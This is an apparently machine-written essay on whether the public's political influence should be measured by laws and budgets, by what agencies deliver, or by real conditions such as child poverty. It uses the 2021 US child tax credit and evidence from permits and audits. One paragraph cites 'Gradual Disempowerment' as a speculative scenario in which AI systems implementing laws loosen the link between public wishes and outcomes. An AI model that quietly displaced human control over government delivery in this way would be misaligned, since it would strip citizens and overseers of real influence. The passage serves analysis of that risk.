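# Measuring influence by laws and budgets or by real conditions

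## Influence, and the steps between a public preference and a changed life

To measure the public's influence in a democracy, researchers ask how much an outcome would change if people's preferences changed. Most use a law, regulation or budget as the outcome. They could instead use what agencies provide once a law is in force, or the conditions in which people live, such as how many are poor or how clean the air is. The public may have a great deal of influence over one of these outcomes and very little over another.

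Child benefits are a useful example. Suppose that voters in some country come to want more generous payments to families with children, mainly because they want fewer children to grow up poor. Four stages lie between a preference of this kind and a change in a child's life:

- preference (P): what people want, here a larger child benefit
- decision (D): a formal act of government, such as a law, regulation or budget vote, here an act that raises the benefit
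- delivery (S, for "service"): what agencies do under the decision, here the payments they make to families
- condition (W, for "world"): a state of the world that people live in, here the share of children in poverty.

Some authors call delivery "output", but others use that word for laws, so "delivery" is the safer term.

### A child benefit, stage by stage

A change at one stage does not guarantee a change at the next. Support for a larger benefit (P) may climb from 45 to 60 percent of voters while the law (D) stays the same, because a second chamber blocks the bill or no party is willing to raise taxes to pay for the increase.

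The United States provides a real example of the later stages. On 11 March 2021, a pandemic relief law raised the federal child tax credit from $2,000 to $3,000 per child, and to $3,600 for children under six. The increase applied only to the 2021 tax year, according to TIGTA's *American Rescue Plan Act* (2022), an audit by the Treasury inspector general who oversees the tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Families could receive up to half of the credit in advance between July and December, or up to $250 a month for an older child and $300 for a younger one. The audits help show what happened after D changed, but they do not address whether a shift in public opinion brought the law about.

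Delivery mostly followed the decision. The IRS issued 216.9 million advance payments worth $93.5 billion, TIGTA (2023) reported in a second audit. The IRS had to estimate who was owed what from the previous year's tax returns and from online tools for people who do not file, and some estimates were wrong. The Trusted Professional, a newspaper for New York accountants, quoted the first audit's finding that from July to November the IRS failed to send 8.3 million payments, worth about $3.7 billion, to 4.1 million eligible taxpayers. That is roughly one in 22 of the payments due, and about $900 for each taxpayer affected. These families could still claim the money when they filed their returns the next year, but during those months D had moved for them and S had fallen short. The difference between what a decision requires and what agencies deliver is the implementation gap. The IRS also sent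 3.3 million payments, worth over $1.1 billion, to 1.5 million taxpayers who should not have received them, so S moved for these taxpayers although D had not.

The change in W depends on how one measures poverty. The federal government publishes two measures. Child poverty fell from 9.7 percent in 2020 to 5.2 percent in 2021 on the Supplemental Poverty Measure, but by only 0.7 percentage points on the official measure, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Expansions to Child Tax Credit Contributed to 46% Decline in Child Poverty* (2022). Both compare a family's income with its needs, but they do not measure the same things, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Poverty in the United States in 2025* (2026). The official measure counts cash income before tax, so it excludes tax credits. A researcher who relied on it could conclude that a large change in delivery had barely affected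 child poverty.

In July 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics corrected errors in the poverty thresholds behind the supplemental figures. The correction lowers the overall poverty rates for 2019 to 2023 by 0.1 to 0.3 points, according to the Census working paper *Revising Supplemental Poverty Measure Estimates from 2019 to 2024* (2026). That is small compared with a fall of 4.5 points among children.

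The credit was not the only thing acting on W. The Annie E. Casey Foundation's *Measuring Access to Opportunity in the United States* (2025) attributes the 2021 low to both the credit and other pandemic relief, and reports that child poverty was back at 13 percent by 2024, after the temporary support had expired. Conditions can also change without any change at the earlier stages. Child poverty falls when employers hire more parents, and it can stay the same despite a larger benefit if landlords raise rents by the same amount.

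### What influence means

The usual definition of influence in political science grew out of work on power in the 1950s. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Robert Dahl began with the intuitive idea that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A man on a street corner who "commands" passing drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, since they would have done so anyway. A police officer who turns traffic off its normal route does have power, because the drivers would otherwise have gone straight on.

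Dahl expressed this as a difference between two probabilities. Let p₁ be the probability that B responds in a certain way if A acts, and p₂ the probability that B responds in that way if A does not act. The amount of power is

M = p₁ − p₂

In one of Dahl's examples, the Senate has a 0.4 chance of voting for a tax increase if the president appeals for it on national television, and a 0.1 chance if the president does not. The president's power over that vote, by means of that appeal, is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.3. If the probabilities are equal, the president has no power over the vote by that means, no matter how often the Senate votes as the president would like.

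Dahl used "power" and "influence" interchangeably and did not equate either with cause, to avoid the philosophical problems of causation. Herbert Simon, however, had treated claims about power as claims about cause in a 1953 article on measuring political power. Jack Nagel adopted the causal reading in a 1975 book, and his definition is now the common one. Dür (2008) quotes it in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*: influence is "a causal relation between the preferences of an actor regarding an outcome" and that outcome.

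This definition refers to preferences, whereas Dahl's formula refers to acts. The difference matters for the child-benefit case because a government may raise the benefit to avoid losing votes, before any voter has written a letter or joined a march. A definition that required a visible act would miss this influence. Dür makes the same point about farm lobbies in the European Union. The European Commission probably anticipates their reaction when it considers reforms, so a quiet lobby is not necessarily weak.

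The relation also has to be causal. Suppose unemployment rises, and voters and ministers both come to favour a larger benefit after reading the same figures. P and D go up together. But if ministers would have done the same even if voters hadn't changed their minds, the voters had no influence on the decision.

Nagel's definition does not specify which outcome to use, so a researcher who adopts it must choose D, S or W, and the choice can change the result. For example, a ten-point rise in support for a larger benefit might lead the legislature to add $50 a month per child, of which families would receive $45 on average, and this would reduce child poverty by half a percentage point. These three figures measure the same voters' influence over D, S and W respectively. If rents then rose to absorb the money, the voters' influence over W could drop to zero while their influence over D and S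 stayed the same.

Dahl's paper gives a reason not to expect a single number that combines influence on laws and budgets with influence on real conditions. Dahl argues that a statement about power must specify its scope, meaning the responses it covers, and that power over different responses cannot validly be added up. In his example, he could get ten students to attend an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near the university from overstaying the parking limit. He thought no one could say who had more power without treating the two relationships as comparable. Comparing dollars of benefit with points of poverty raises a similar difficulty.

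Researchers can also miss influence by looking at only one stage of policymaking. Dür points out that interest groups can exert influence when officials set the agenda, when legislators make the final decision, or when agencies carry it out. A researcher who sees a European directive pass with little lobbying might infer that interest groups had no effect, even if they had shaped the text before the Commission proposed it.

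### Responsiveness and congruence

Two other common terms in this research, responsiveness and congruence, are easy to confuse. Responsiveness is how much an outcome moves when preferences move. Congruence is how closely an outcome matches what people want, whatever caused the match. Matsusaka (2025) illustrates the difference in *“Congruence” and “Responsiveness” in the Study of Representation* with two governments that each start with a minimum wage of $11. Citizens under government A first want $10 and later want $11. Government A does nothing, so its wage now matches what its citizens want even though it has not responded to them. Citizens under government B first want $8 and later want $9, and government B raises its wage to $12. It has responded dollar for dollar, but its wage is still $3 higher than its citizens want.

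The citizens under A got what they wanted without having affected anything. The political theorist Brian Barry called this luck, and the essay *Power and Luck* quotes his definition of it as "the probability of getting what you want without trying". Congruence on its own is therefore weak evidence of influence. Responsiveness is closer to influence but not identical to it, because researchers usually estimate responsiveness as the slope β in the line Y = α + βY*, where Y* is what constituents want and Y is what the government or legislator does. A positive β could reflect influence, but it could also arise because voters and politicians reacted to the same events, or because politicians persuaded the voters.

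The distinction between responsiveness and congruence also matters in real data. Matsusaka collected 4,192 votes by state legislators on 33 American laws that later went to a referendum, so legislators and voters had judged the same laws. Legislators voted with the majority in their district 66 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random voting. Each extra percentage point of support in a district was associated with a 1.08-point higher chance that its legislator voted yes, which looks like strong responsiveness. But when Matsusaka compared groups of votes, the more responsive group was sometimes more congruent, sometimes less congruent and sometimes no different. Laws that reach a referendum tend to be more controversial than most, so the 66 percent may not hold for ordinary legislation, but this limitation does not make responsiveness a valid substitute for congruence.

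Studies of policies rather than individual legislators' votes reach similar conclusions. Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, examined 39 policies across the American states and found that they were highly responsive to opinion but matched what the majority wanted only half the time. Simonovits, Guess and Nagler (2019), in *Responsiveness without Representation*, measured both preferences and minimum wages in dollars, so they could calculate the size of the mismatch. They found that state minimum wages tracked differences in opinion between states, but the average state's wage was about $2 lower than its residents wanted.

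Even within the decision stage, the score seems to depend on which outcome is measured. In a separate article in *The Journal of Politics*, Matsusaka (2025) compares the 66 percent match for legislators' votes with earlier findings that policies match majority opinion only about half the time. The studies cover different issues, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a high match rate for legislators' votes need not mean a high rate for state policies, or vice versa.

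### Which outcome to measure

All of these studies stop at D. That is reasonable if delivery and conditions can be relied on to follow decisions at least roughly, but there is now a specific reason to ask whether they will. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) describes states in which people still vote and politicians still nominally decide, while AI systems carry out much of the law. This is an argument about a possible future, not a finding about any existing government. But if delivery or conditions in such a state came to depend less on what people want while its laws stayed responsive, a study of its laws alone would not detect the change, which can be called decoupling.

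There are three positions on which outcome to use. The first is to measure decisions, because elected representatives control them and voters can hold representatives responsible for them. The second is to measure delivery, because families live on the payments they receive, whatever the statute provides. The third is to measure conditions, because voters who ask for a larger child benefit mostly want fewer poor children, and would not be satisfied with a well-run payment scheme that left child poverty unchanged.

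## The case for measuring formal decisions

The argument for using decisions (D) as the outcome variable is that a study of how much people influence their government should measure something the government itself produces. A legislature can set the child benefit at $300 a month by voting for it, but it cannot set the child poverty rate at 5 percent that way, because wages, rents and the state of the economy also affect how many families are poor.

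Measuring the public's influence by real conditions, such as economic growth, can be misleading. Voters care a great deal about growth, but other factors typically dwarf the effect of policy on it, as Wlezien points out in *On Policy Responsiveness*. A researcher who used growth as the outcome might therefore mistake the government's limited influence over growth for limited public influence over the government.

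Decisions are also easier to date and to attribute. Anyone can look up when the expanded American child tax credit became law and how each member of Congress voted on it. Dates let researchers check the order of events. If voters wanted more spending first and the government provided it later, that is better evidence of influence than high support and high spending in the same year. According to Wlezien, studies that follow preferences and policy over time find that policy changes after preferences do, and there is little evidence that preferences shift ahead of policies politicians have already planned. Child poverty has no comparable date, because the rate in any one year reflects laws passed over decades and many other factors.

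Another argument is moral. A state exercises its power over people largely through formal decisions, as when it takes part of a person's wages or sends someone to prison. On this view, the public's influence over those decisions matters whether or not they turn out well.

### Equal influence, not equal satisfaction

The philosopher Niko Kolodny has developed the moral argument in most detail. His paper *Rule Over None II* (2014) denies that the case for democracy is that it gives people what they want. His book *The Pecking Order* (2023) starts from an objection to social hierarchy. He holds that people have a claim not to be one another's inferiors, and that a state seems to threaten this because some people in it hold power over everyone else. Part of his answer is a condition he calls Equal Influence, which requires that everyone subject to such power have "as much opportunity as any other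 individual for informed, autonomous influence" over decisions about its use (quoted in Bistagnino 2025, *Rescuing Democratic Representation From Equal Influence*).

Equal influence is different from equal satisfaction. A voter on the losing side of a fair referendum had as much influence as a voter on the winning side, but did not get the policy she wanted.

Kolodny (2025) applies this to elected politicians in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, a reply to critics. Once in office, they should try to carry out the aims that voters could have predicted at the election. If they pursue a policy that no one could plausibly interpret as the people's will, their decision may be right, but it is not democratic. This standard favours D over W. A government meets it by raising the child benefit as promised, even if a recession then pushes more families into poverty.

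Most people deal with officials rather than legislators, however, and nobody elects the caseworker who handles a benefit claim. Kolodny's solution, as Bistagnino explains it, is that equality at the top of the hierarchy makes up for inequality lower down if the people control the top officials and the top officials control the rest. Officials should also have no more discretion than their job requires. Both parts of this solution assume that control reaches the caseworker. If it does not, an equal share of influence over the law gives a family little protection against the person who applies it. The moral case for measuring decisions therefore relies on an assumption about delivery (S) that a researcher cannot check by looking at decisions alone.

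Bistagnino instead objects that Kolodny's account is too one-directional, because in a healthy democracy politicians also change what voters want by discussing it with them. Kolodny replies that his view allows politicians to persuade voters by rational argument, but not to press on when the argument has clearly failed. This matters for measurement because a legislator who talks constituents into supporting a bill and then votes for it will look responsive, even though some of the influence went from the legislator to the constituents.

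The political scientist Larry Bartels uses Kolodny's distinction to sort research on political inequality. Many studies measure congruence by comparing how often rich and poor people get the policies they prefer. Bartels argues that one can learn little about justice from such figures without also knowing how well people's preferences match their interests. Equal influence has a firmer basis in democratic theory, and studying it requires estimating how far each group's preferences cause policy to change, which is how Nagel defines influence.

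Bartels notes that measuring congruence requires putting opinion and policy on the same scale, which is often impossible, while measuring influence only requires knowing whether one moves with the other. But a researcher who measures influence must also rule out other explanations. For example, a foreign threat may make both the public and its leaders want a larger defence budget, and generous welfare states may create public support for welfare rather than result from it.

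In one of Bartels's examples, Mads Elkjær and Torben Iversen compared social spending in 21 rich democracies with support for redistribution in each income class, and concluded that the middle class largely decided the level of spending. But the middle class's apparent effect disappeared once the analysis included which parties had governed each country.

### The standard model

Most of this research uses some version of the line whose slope measures responsiveness. With D for the actual policy and D* for the level that the average or median citizen wants, Wlezien writes it as

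D = a + B·D* + e

B is the slope, and the intercept a shifts policy up or down by the same amount whatever people want. The last term, e, covers all other influences, such as a budget crisis or a court ruling. Researchers can use the equation to compare countries, states, policy areas or years.

Suppose that, for a monthly child benefit, a is $50, B is 0.5 and e is 0. The government pays $150 where citizens want $200, and $200 where they want $300. The policy is responsive, but it rises by only 50 cents for each extra dollar people want. Where citizens want $100, they get $100, although the government is no more responsive to them than to the others. Policy matches preferences everywhere only if a is 0, B is 1 and e is always 0. If B is too high, policy is more liberal than people want in liberal places and more conservative than they want in conservative ones.

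B measures influence only if the other causes of policy, in e, are unrelated to what people want. The model also requires researchers to know D*, which surveys seldom ask for. A poll might ask whether the minimum wage should be $12, but people who say yes may prefer $15 or even $11. Other polls ask whether the government spends too little, too much or about the right amount. The answers depend on the wording. Large majorities of Americans want to spend less on "welfare" and more on "the poor". So in most policy areas, researchers can estimate whether policy moves with opinion more reliably than whether it is at the level people want.

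The equation would work just as well with benefits paid or the child poverty rate in place of D. But Wlezien observes that virtually all research on the link between opinion and policy looks at policy decisions, usually laws.

### Whose preferences become policy

The best-known study of this kind is Martin Gilens's *Affluence and Influence* (2012). Gilens took 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002, and estimated support for each among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income. According to Persson and Sundell's conference draft *Responsiveness gaps* (2021), he then coded whether each change had been made four years later. The outcome was therefore yes or no, and the slope measured how much the chance of adoption rose with support.

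More popular changes were more likely to be adopted. Yet even when nearly everyone at the 90th income percentile wanted a change, its chance of adoption was only just over half, which Gilens attributed to a bias towards the status quo. When he put the preferences of the poor, the middle and the rich into the same regression, only those of the rich influenced policy.

But majorities of rich and middle-income people agreed on over 90 percent of the proposals, and average support differed by less than 6 percentage points between the two groups. Middle-income voters could therefore still see many of their preferred policies adopted simply because richer people also preferred them. Gilens and his co-author Benjamin Page call this "democracy by coincidence", and it is an example of what Barry called luck.

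Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Wlezien (2017) used the same data to ask who wins when majorities of the two groups disagree. Wlezien reports that the rich won about 53 percent of the time, where winning means that a change they supported went through or a change they opposed failed. The gap was wider for getting changes adopted. Governments adopted 36 percent of the changes that the rich supported and the middle opposed, compared with 26 percent of those that the middle supported and the rich opposed. When the poor supported a change that the other two groups opposed, it went through only 19 percent of the time.

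The authors found the near-even split encouraging, but Bartels did not think it justified optimism. The rich and the middle disagreed on only 185 proposals, and discarding the rest made the key estimates four or five times less precise. A fair coin tossed 185 times would land at least this far from an even split more than 40 percent of the time, so the result is compatible with no advantage for the rich or with a fairly large one. The same authors found strong evidence of unequal influence on proposals where the two majorities agreed. This is possible because the level of support can differ between groups even when their majorities agree. If 80 percent of the rich and 51 percent of the middle support a change, its adoption may still depend mainly on the level of support among the rich.

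The more basic problem is that a win rate measures how often policy matches a group's preferences, which can happen without the group having any influence. If officials ignored both groups and acted on their own views, each group might still win about half of its disagreements with the other. Wlezien acknowledges that an even split is also not what we would expect if the middle class were in charge, because the rich would then never win. Gilens's regression addresses influence more directly, but it could also mistake officials' own preferences for the influence of the rich people who share them.

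Research outside the United States has found a similar gap in congruence. The largest comparison, *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (Persson and Sundell 2023), covers about 3,000 policy proposals in 30 European countries from 1978 to 2017. It uses a measure taken from Bartels, the share of each income group that got its way. When 70 percent of the rich and 60 percent of the poor support a proposal, their scores are 70 and 60 if the government adopts it, and 30 and 40 if it does not.

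| Income group | Average support for change | Average congruence after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest 20 percent | 51.3% | 53.7% |
| Middle 60 percent | 49.8% | 55.1% |
| Richest 20 percent | 48.0% | 57.1% |

The difference between rich and poor is only 3.4 percentage points, but the rich had the higher average score in 92 percent of the years studied. Persson and Sundell found no sign that the gap was larger in countries with more economic inequality, weaker rules on campaign donations, lower voter turnout or fewer union members.

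The ranking in the table changes with the measure used. When Persson and Sundell instead counted how often policy matched the view of each group's majority, the middle scored 51 percent, ahead of the rich at 48 percent and the poor at 40 percent. The table also shows that the rich were less keen on change than the poor, so any tendency of governments to leave things as they are could put the rich ahead without their influencing anyone. Persson and Sundell say their data show correlations and cannot establish that opinion caused policy.

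Their coders marked a proposal as "implemented" if the government had made an official decision or, where the survey question was about an outcome, if that outcome had occurred. The label therefore doesn't always mean that a policy was delivered. The coders used parliamentary minutes, budgets and administrative files, as well as records of events such as the closure of nuclear power plants. Where the law and actual practice differed, they followed the law, so a rule that no agency enforced, or that a parliament had adopted only for show, would count as implemented. The scores mainly concern D but include some events further along the chain.

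### Money voted and money spent

Budgets are harder to measure than they look because, although they are already in dollars, each one produces more than one figure. In the United States, Congress votes an appropriation, which allows an agency to commit money. The agency then signs contracts and pays its bills. These payments, called outlays, may come years later and may not add up to the amount Congress approved.

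Researchers have used both appropriations and outlays to measure "policy". In *Measures and Models of Budgetary Policy*, Wlezien and Soroka (2003) compared the two over time in different areas of the federal budget. They found that the relationship varied considerably by area, and warned that using one or the other could lead to very different conclusions about the politics of budgeting.

Members of Congress are often suspected of pork-barrel politics, or using their seats on powerful committees to send money to their own districts. Hammond and Rosenstiel (2020), in *Measuring the Influence of Political Actors on the Federal Budget*, found no such effect when they used the spending figures from an earlier study. When they ran the same analysis on appropriations for military construction, they found strong evidence that legislators did use their committee positions to benefit their districts.

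Hammond and Rosenstiel's explanation is also the main reply that defenders of D can make. Spending comes after the vote that authorised it, depends on several actors, and introduces measurement error. A researcher who wants to know what legislators did should therefore look at the appropriation, which legislators control. On this view, researchers should respond to the gap between money voted and money spent by measuring the decision more carefully rather than measuring something else.

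This reply is good if the question is about legislators, but weaker if the question is how much influence the public has over the government as a whole. The effect could be missing from the spending data because those data were too noisy to show it, or because the committee members' advantage had faded by the time agencies spent the money. The appropriations would give a better picture of where the money went only if the problem was noise.

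Presidents can also intervene between the vote and the payment. An interview in the Niskanen Center's *Who now directs spending Congress or the president* recounts how Harry Truman signed a budget that gave the Air Force more than he wanted, then placed the extra money in reserve to avoid spending it. Defenders of D could count Truman's order as another formal decision, since an elected president made it, but they would then have two conflicting decisions. The appropriation would count as a success for a voter who had wanted a larger Air Force, even though the extra money was never spent.

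## The case for measuring what government delivers

The basic argument for using delivery (S) as the outcome variable is that a voter who wants a larger child benefit gains little by influencing the law if the money never arrives.

Most studies of responsiveness use what the political scientist Bernard Steunenberg calls the policy-as-adopted. In *Different shades of responsiveness* (2019), he proposed that researchers also study the policy-as-implemented if citizens have preferences about what governments deliver as well. He added that researchers should specify which of the two they are studying and whose preferences they are comparing it with. His article was part of a debate on responsiveness in the European Union, which Zhelyazkova, Bølstad and Meijers (2019) introduced in *Understanding responsiveness in European Union politics*.

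A study of decisions (D) can overstate the public's influence if agencies fail to carry out the laws that voters wanted. It can also understate that influence, because preferences may affect delivery without changing any formal decision. For example, rising support for a larger child benefit might lead caseworkers in sympathetic towns to start approving borderline claims even though the law stays the same, in which case the public would have influenced S without influencing D.

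### One directive, many versions

Steunenberg drew on research into how EU countries carry out EU law. Much of this law consists of directives, which set goals that member states must meet. Each state writes the directive into its own law, a step called transposition, and its agencies then apply that law. The policy can change at either step.

Some of this variation is legal. Thomann and Sager (2017), in *Moving beyond legal compliance*, describe how governments "customise" directives to suit local circumstances, and some that comply fully go beyond the minimum. They distinguish conformance (how closely a state follows the central blueprint) from performance (whether the policy solves the problem it targets). Most research on the EU has examined conformance, usually by checking whether states transposed a directive correctly and on time. Yet they report growing evidence that legal compliance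 may sometimes be unrelated to how agencies apply the law. In those cases, a researcher who knew only that a country had passed the right statute would know very little about S.

There is less evidence that the variation follows what people want. Spendzharova (2013) examined how quickly ten member states transposed 143 environmental directives and found that states were faster when environmental issues mattered to the governing parties. This study concerns D, and the preferences of parties rather than those of the public.

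*When Practice Goes beyond Legislators' Expectations* (2018) found that the people who apply EU law often come closer to its requirements than their national legislation does. They tend to do this where domestic rules are incomplete or ambiguous, and whether they do depends on how much support the EU policy has in society. Public preferences could therefore affect delivery without a change in national law. *You can't have one without the other* found that implementation across 24 member states was better where civic participation was high and governments routinely consulted civil society organisations. But this worked only where the bureaucracy had the capacity to accommodate what those groups wanted, so civil society had little effect in the countries that most needed it.

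Both findings fit Steunenberg's claim that citizens' preferences sometimes affect policy as it is implemented, but a common cause could also explain them. For example, a long national tradition of environmental protection could produce both public support for a directive and diligent inspectors. Organised groups may also want something different from the average citizen.

### Rules on paper and rules in practice

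Some of the clearest evidence that what governments deliver can differ from what they decide comes from a postal rule that is the same almost everywhere. An international convention requires countries to return undeliverable foreign letters to the sending country within 30 days. *Building State Capability* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2017) recounts a study in which researchers posted ten misaddressed letters to each of 159 countries. Finland, Norway and Uruguay returned all of them within 90 days, while 25 countries returned none in that time. A study of decisions would have given all of these countries the same score.

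Construction permits allow a more detailed comparison, because the World Bank has collected separate data on the law and on what firms experience. For *Doing Business*, an annual report since discontinued, the Bank sent questionnaires to architects, construction lawyers, public officials and other experts. According to the report's *Dealing with Construction Permits methodology*, the Bank divided the building of a warehouse into procedures and used the answers to calculate how long each would take. For its Enterprise Surveys, the Bank asked firms that had obtained a permit how many days it took.

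*How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) found that the median time was 177 days under the law but 30 days in firms' reports, according to a summary by the think tank LIRNEasia (2015). The gap was also large within individual countries. In India in 2014, the legal process took about 180 days, while firms reported an average of 33 days and a range of one to 365 days, according to *Doing business in a deals world* (Kar, Pritchett and colleagues, 2019).

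Reported times hardly rose with legal times, so the law was a poor guide to differences in delivery. It would have been a good guide if firms everywhere had taken about a sixth of the legal time. An earlier paper, Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett's *How Business is Done and the 'Doing Business' Indicators* (2010), compared over 100 countries and looked separately at fast and slow firms. The legal time ranged from 77 to 601 days. Over this range, the predicted wait for a permit rose by only 2.7 days for a fast firm, at the 25th percentile of waiting times, and by 130 days for a slow firm, at the 90th.

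Changes over time show a similar pattern. Andrews and colleagues note that in two-thirds of the countries that shortened the legal process, the time firms reported stayed the same or increased. If voters in such a country had persuaded their government to shorten the legal process for permits, a study of D would count this as influence, even though firms waited at least as long as before.

Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett conclude that strict regulation, when weakly enforced, creates room for "deals" rather than rules that everyone follows. Under a deal, what happens to a firm depends on who its owners know or pay. In *Deals versus Rules*, Pritchett compares this to the weather. Phoenix is 43°F warmer than Minneapolis on an average January afternoon, but a survey of the temperatures people were experiencing would find similar averages in the two cities, because most people in Minneapolis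 would be indoors, though the few outside would be very cold.

Practice can even be looser where the law is stricter. Kar and colleagues found that in countries with very weak administrations, longer legal procedures were associated with more firms getting a permit in under 15 days, which they treat as a likely sign of evasion. Pritchett (2019) reports in *The 'big stuck' in state capability and premature load bearing* that the legal process in Sudan took 270 days in 2014, but 101 of 108 firms reported getting their permit in under 15 days, and the median was five days. A researcher who used the law to estimate delivery in such countries could get the direction of the relationship wrong.

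The comparison is rough. The experts described a standard warehouse, while firms put up many kinds of buildings, some of which need fewer checks. The survey misses firms that gave up or built without a permit. A quick permit may also come from an efficient office, as it probably does in Malaysia, where most permits are quick too. These problems make the size of the gap uncertain, and errors in the experts' estimates would weaken the link between legal and reported times. But only very large errors could hide a strong link across more than 100 countries.

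### Institutions adopted for show

Some governments pass laws and set up agencies that resemble those of well-run states but do not work like them. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2013), in *Looking Like a State*, call this isomorphic mimicry and argue that the outward forms "camouflage a persistent lack of function". The idea comes partly from biology, where a harmless snake may have the same coloured bands as a venomous one.

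Andrews and colleagues use Uganda as an example. In 2012 the watchdog Global Integrity gave its anti-corruption laws 99 out of 100, but the country also had the largest rated gap between law and practice. When they arrived in Kampala for a workshop, newspapers were reporting that Britain had halted funding for a large project because of corruption. Mozambique's system for managing public money ranked third in Africa on criteria set by donors, behind South Africa's and Mauritius's. It earned a B for its written rules and a C for practice.

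Governments adopt such reforms partly because foreign donors reward them. A government may have passed an anti-corruption law to please a lender rather than its voters, so the law is unreliable evidence of public influence. Even if voters did demand the law, its passage does not show that officials stopped taking bribes.

These examples come from poorer countries, whereas most research on responsiveness covers rich democracies, where the gap between D and S may be much smaller. For example, the IRS sent out most of the advance child tax credit payments due in 2021, so a researcher would have reached similar conclusions about influence from the law and from the payments. The choice of measure matters most where administration is weak, or where officials have to do something harder to observe than send money.

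### Measuring a benefit, an inspection and a permit

A delivery measure should cover both people who did not get what the law promised and people who got something the law did not allow. The table gives an example for each of three policies.

| Policy | What the decision requires | Possible delivery measure | Where the data come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Pay a set amount to eligible households | Share of eligible households paid in full; share of payments that went to others | Payment records, audits and household interviews |
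| Inspection regime | Check whether factories exceed a pollution limit | Share of factories inspected; difference between reported and actual emissions | Inspection reports and independent readings |
| Permit | Approve only applicants who qualify | Days to a decision; share of permits issued after the required checks | Agency registers, surveys of applicants and repeat tests |

The choice of data can change the result for each policy. While working for the World Bank, Pritchett checked government reports on a subsidised rice programme in Indonesia. Officials at each level assured him that every listed household was getting its full allotment and that nobody else was getting any. Within about 15 minutes in a village, he learned that the village head was sharing the rice among many more people. When Pritchett asked the officials why they had vouched for the reports, one replied that nobody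 from the World Bank had ever wanted to know the truth before.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Andrews and colleagues explain that because the factories chose and paid the auditors, the auditors reported nearly all of them as just below the legal limit. Many factories emitted two or three times as much as reported. The auditors also greatly overstated the emissions of many others, perhaps because they had not visited and wrote down a figure that would not attract attention. A count of completed audits would have made the system look almost perfect.

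Driving licences in Delhi are an example of the third policy. Researchers followed a group of applicants in 2004 and found that 70 percent of those who obtained a licence had hired a "tout", or fixer. Only 12 percent of those who hired a tout took the legally required driving test, compared with 94 percent of those who did not. When the researchers gave their own driving test, they found that two-thirds of those who had got a licence through a tout could not drive. The touts improved delivery for applicants who wanted a licence quickly but made it worse for members of the public who wanted safe roads. Measuring the number of days it takes to get a licence would reflect only the applicants' preference.

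### Local influence or defiance of the majority

One objection to measuring delivery is that it may reward officials for ignoring the law. Suppose a national majority votes for strict limits on pollution, but inspectors in a mining town rarely enforce them because most residents fear for their jobs. Delivery in the town matches local opinion but not national opinion. On Kolodny's view, the residents already had an equal say when the country chose the law, so letting them weaken it gives them more than an equal share of influence.

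Steunenberg thinks local preferences are an important reason countries implement EU law differently, and his advice to specify the relevant citizens partly answers the objection. A researcher can compare S with local and national opinion separately, and report that influence over inspections has shifted from the country to the town. Knowing how much freedom the law gave officials also helps. A government that uses a choice left open by a directive differs from a village head who gives away rice meant for listed households. Even so, Andrews and colleagues suggest that sharing the rice more widely may have been desirable in some ways. Measurement cannot settle whether the village or the nation should have had the final say.

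A match between what government delivers and local opinion also does not prove that local people had influence. The inspectors may be protecting their relatives' jobs or taking money from the mine.

### Patchy data from interested parties

Another objection is that laws are public, but data on delivery are often missing. Thomann and Sager point out that the EU has traditionally left enforcement to its member states, so there is little comprehensive data on it. In Haiti, the World Bank's *Enterprise Survey 2019* (2020) obtained only 23 valid answers to its question about how long it takes to get a construction permit. Kar and colleagues included only surveys with at least 30 firms, so Haiti's would not have qualified.

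The available data often come from the agency being judged. The World Bank rated a community development project in Kenya "Satisfactory" from 2003 until a forensic audit in 2010. The audit covered seven districts and found that 84 percent of spending on one part of the project was suspected to be fraudulent or questionable. In Rajasthan, India, researchers helped introduce closer monitoring of nurses' attendance at clinics. After 18 months, the nurses' recorded absences had fallen even though fewer nurses were at work, because the clinics were marking many more of them as "exempted from duty".

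These cases are a good reason to distrust an agency's own figures, but a weaker reason to go back to measuring D. A researcher who relied on the law requiring nurses to attend would have known even less about whether they did. Data from outside the agency can help, as the misaddressed letters did, but such checks usually cover one service for a short time. To estimate how responsive delivery is, a researcher would need comparable figures for many places or years, and surveys of what people there wanted.

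## The case for measuring conditions in the world

People often care more about results than about the policies that produce them. A voter who supports a larger child benefit because she wants fewer children in poverty would probably accept a different policy that reduced child poverty more. If most voters think this way, researchers who want to know whether the public gets what it wants should measure conditions (W), such as the child poverty rate, rather than laws or payments.

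Wlezien's own model uses decisions, but in an appendix he suggests that where people can see conditions more easily than policies, they may judge the policies by the conditions. He gives the example of pollution, citing research by Ross Buchanan on 319 American metropolitan areas from 2010 to 2018. Buchanan measured public concern by how often people searched Google for terms such as "smog". Searches rose when the local air got dirtier and fell when authorities across the state took more action against polluters. They barely changed with pollution elsewhere in the state or with local enforcement. Buchanan argues that people use whatever information is easiest to get. Everyone breathes the local air, but few people hear about a local inspector's work unless a journalist reports it.

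Many conditions are harder to observe than smog. Wlezien gives national security and the results of most regulation as examples. Even when people can see a condition, they may not know who is responsible. The air may be cleaner because a regulator acted or because a factory closed.

### Policies that people value for themselves

Some preferences are about the policy itself. A voter who thinks the state should never kill a prisoner may not change her mind if she learns that executions reduce murder, and one who thinks murderers deserve to die may not care whether executions deter anyone. The murder rate would be the wrong outcome to measure for both. Many people on each side of the abortion debate likewise care about what the law permits, whatever its effect on health or birth rates.

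The choice between D and W may matter less for outcomes that governments mostly control, such as access to abortion, which is Wlezien's example. But law and practice can still diverge. Californians voted against abolishing the death penalty in 2012 and 2016, although the state had not executed anyone since 2006. Opponents who wanted to change the law lost both votes, but those who objected to executions already had most of what they wanted.

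Researchers therefore need to know what a preference is about before they choose which outcome to measure, and they can rarely learn this from polls. When asked whether the government should raise the child benefit, some people may say yes because they want less poverty and others because they think parents deserve the money. Some may mainly want politicians to pay attention to the problem, and Wlezien thinks this attention could be an end in itself for some citizens.

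### Politicians who break promises to get results

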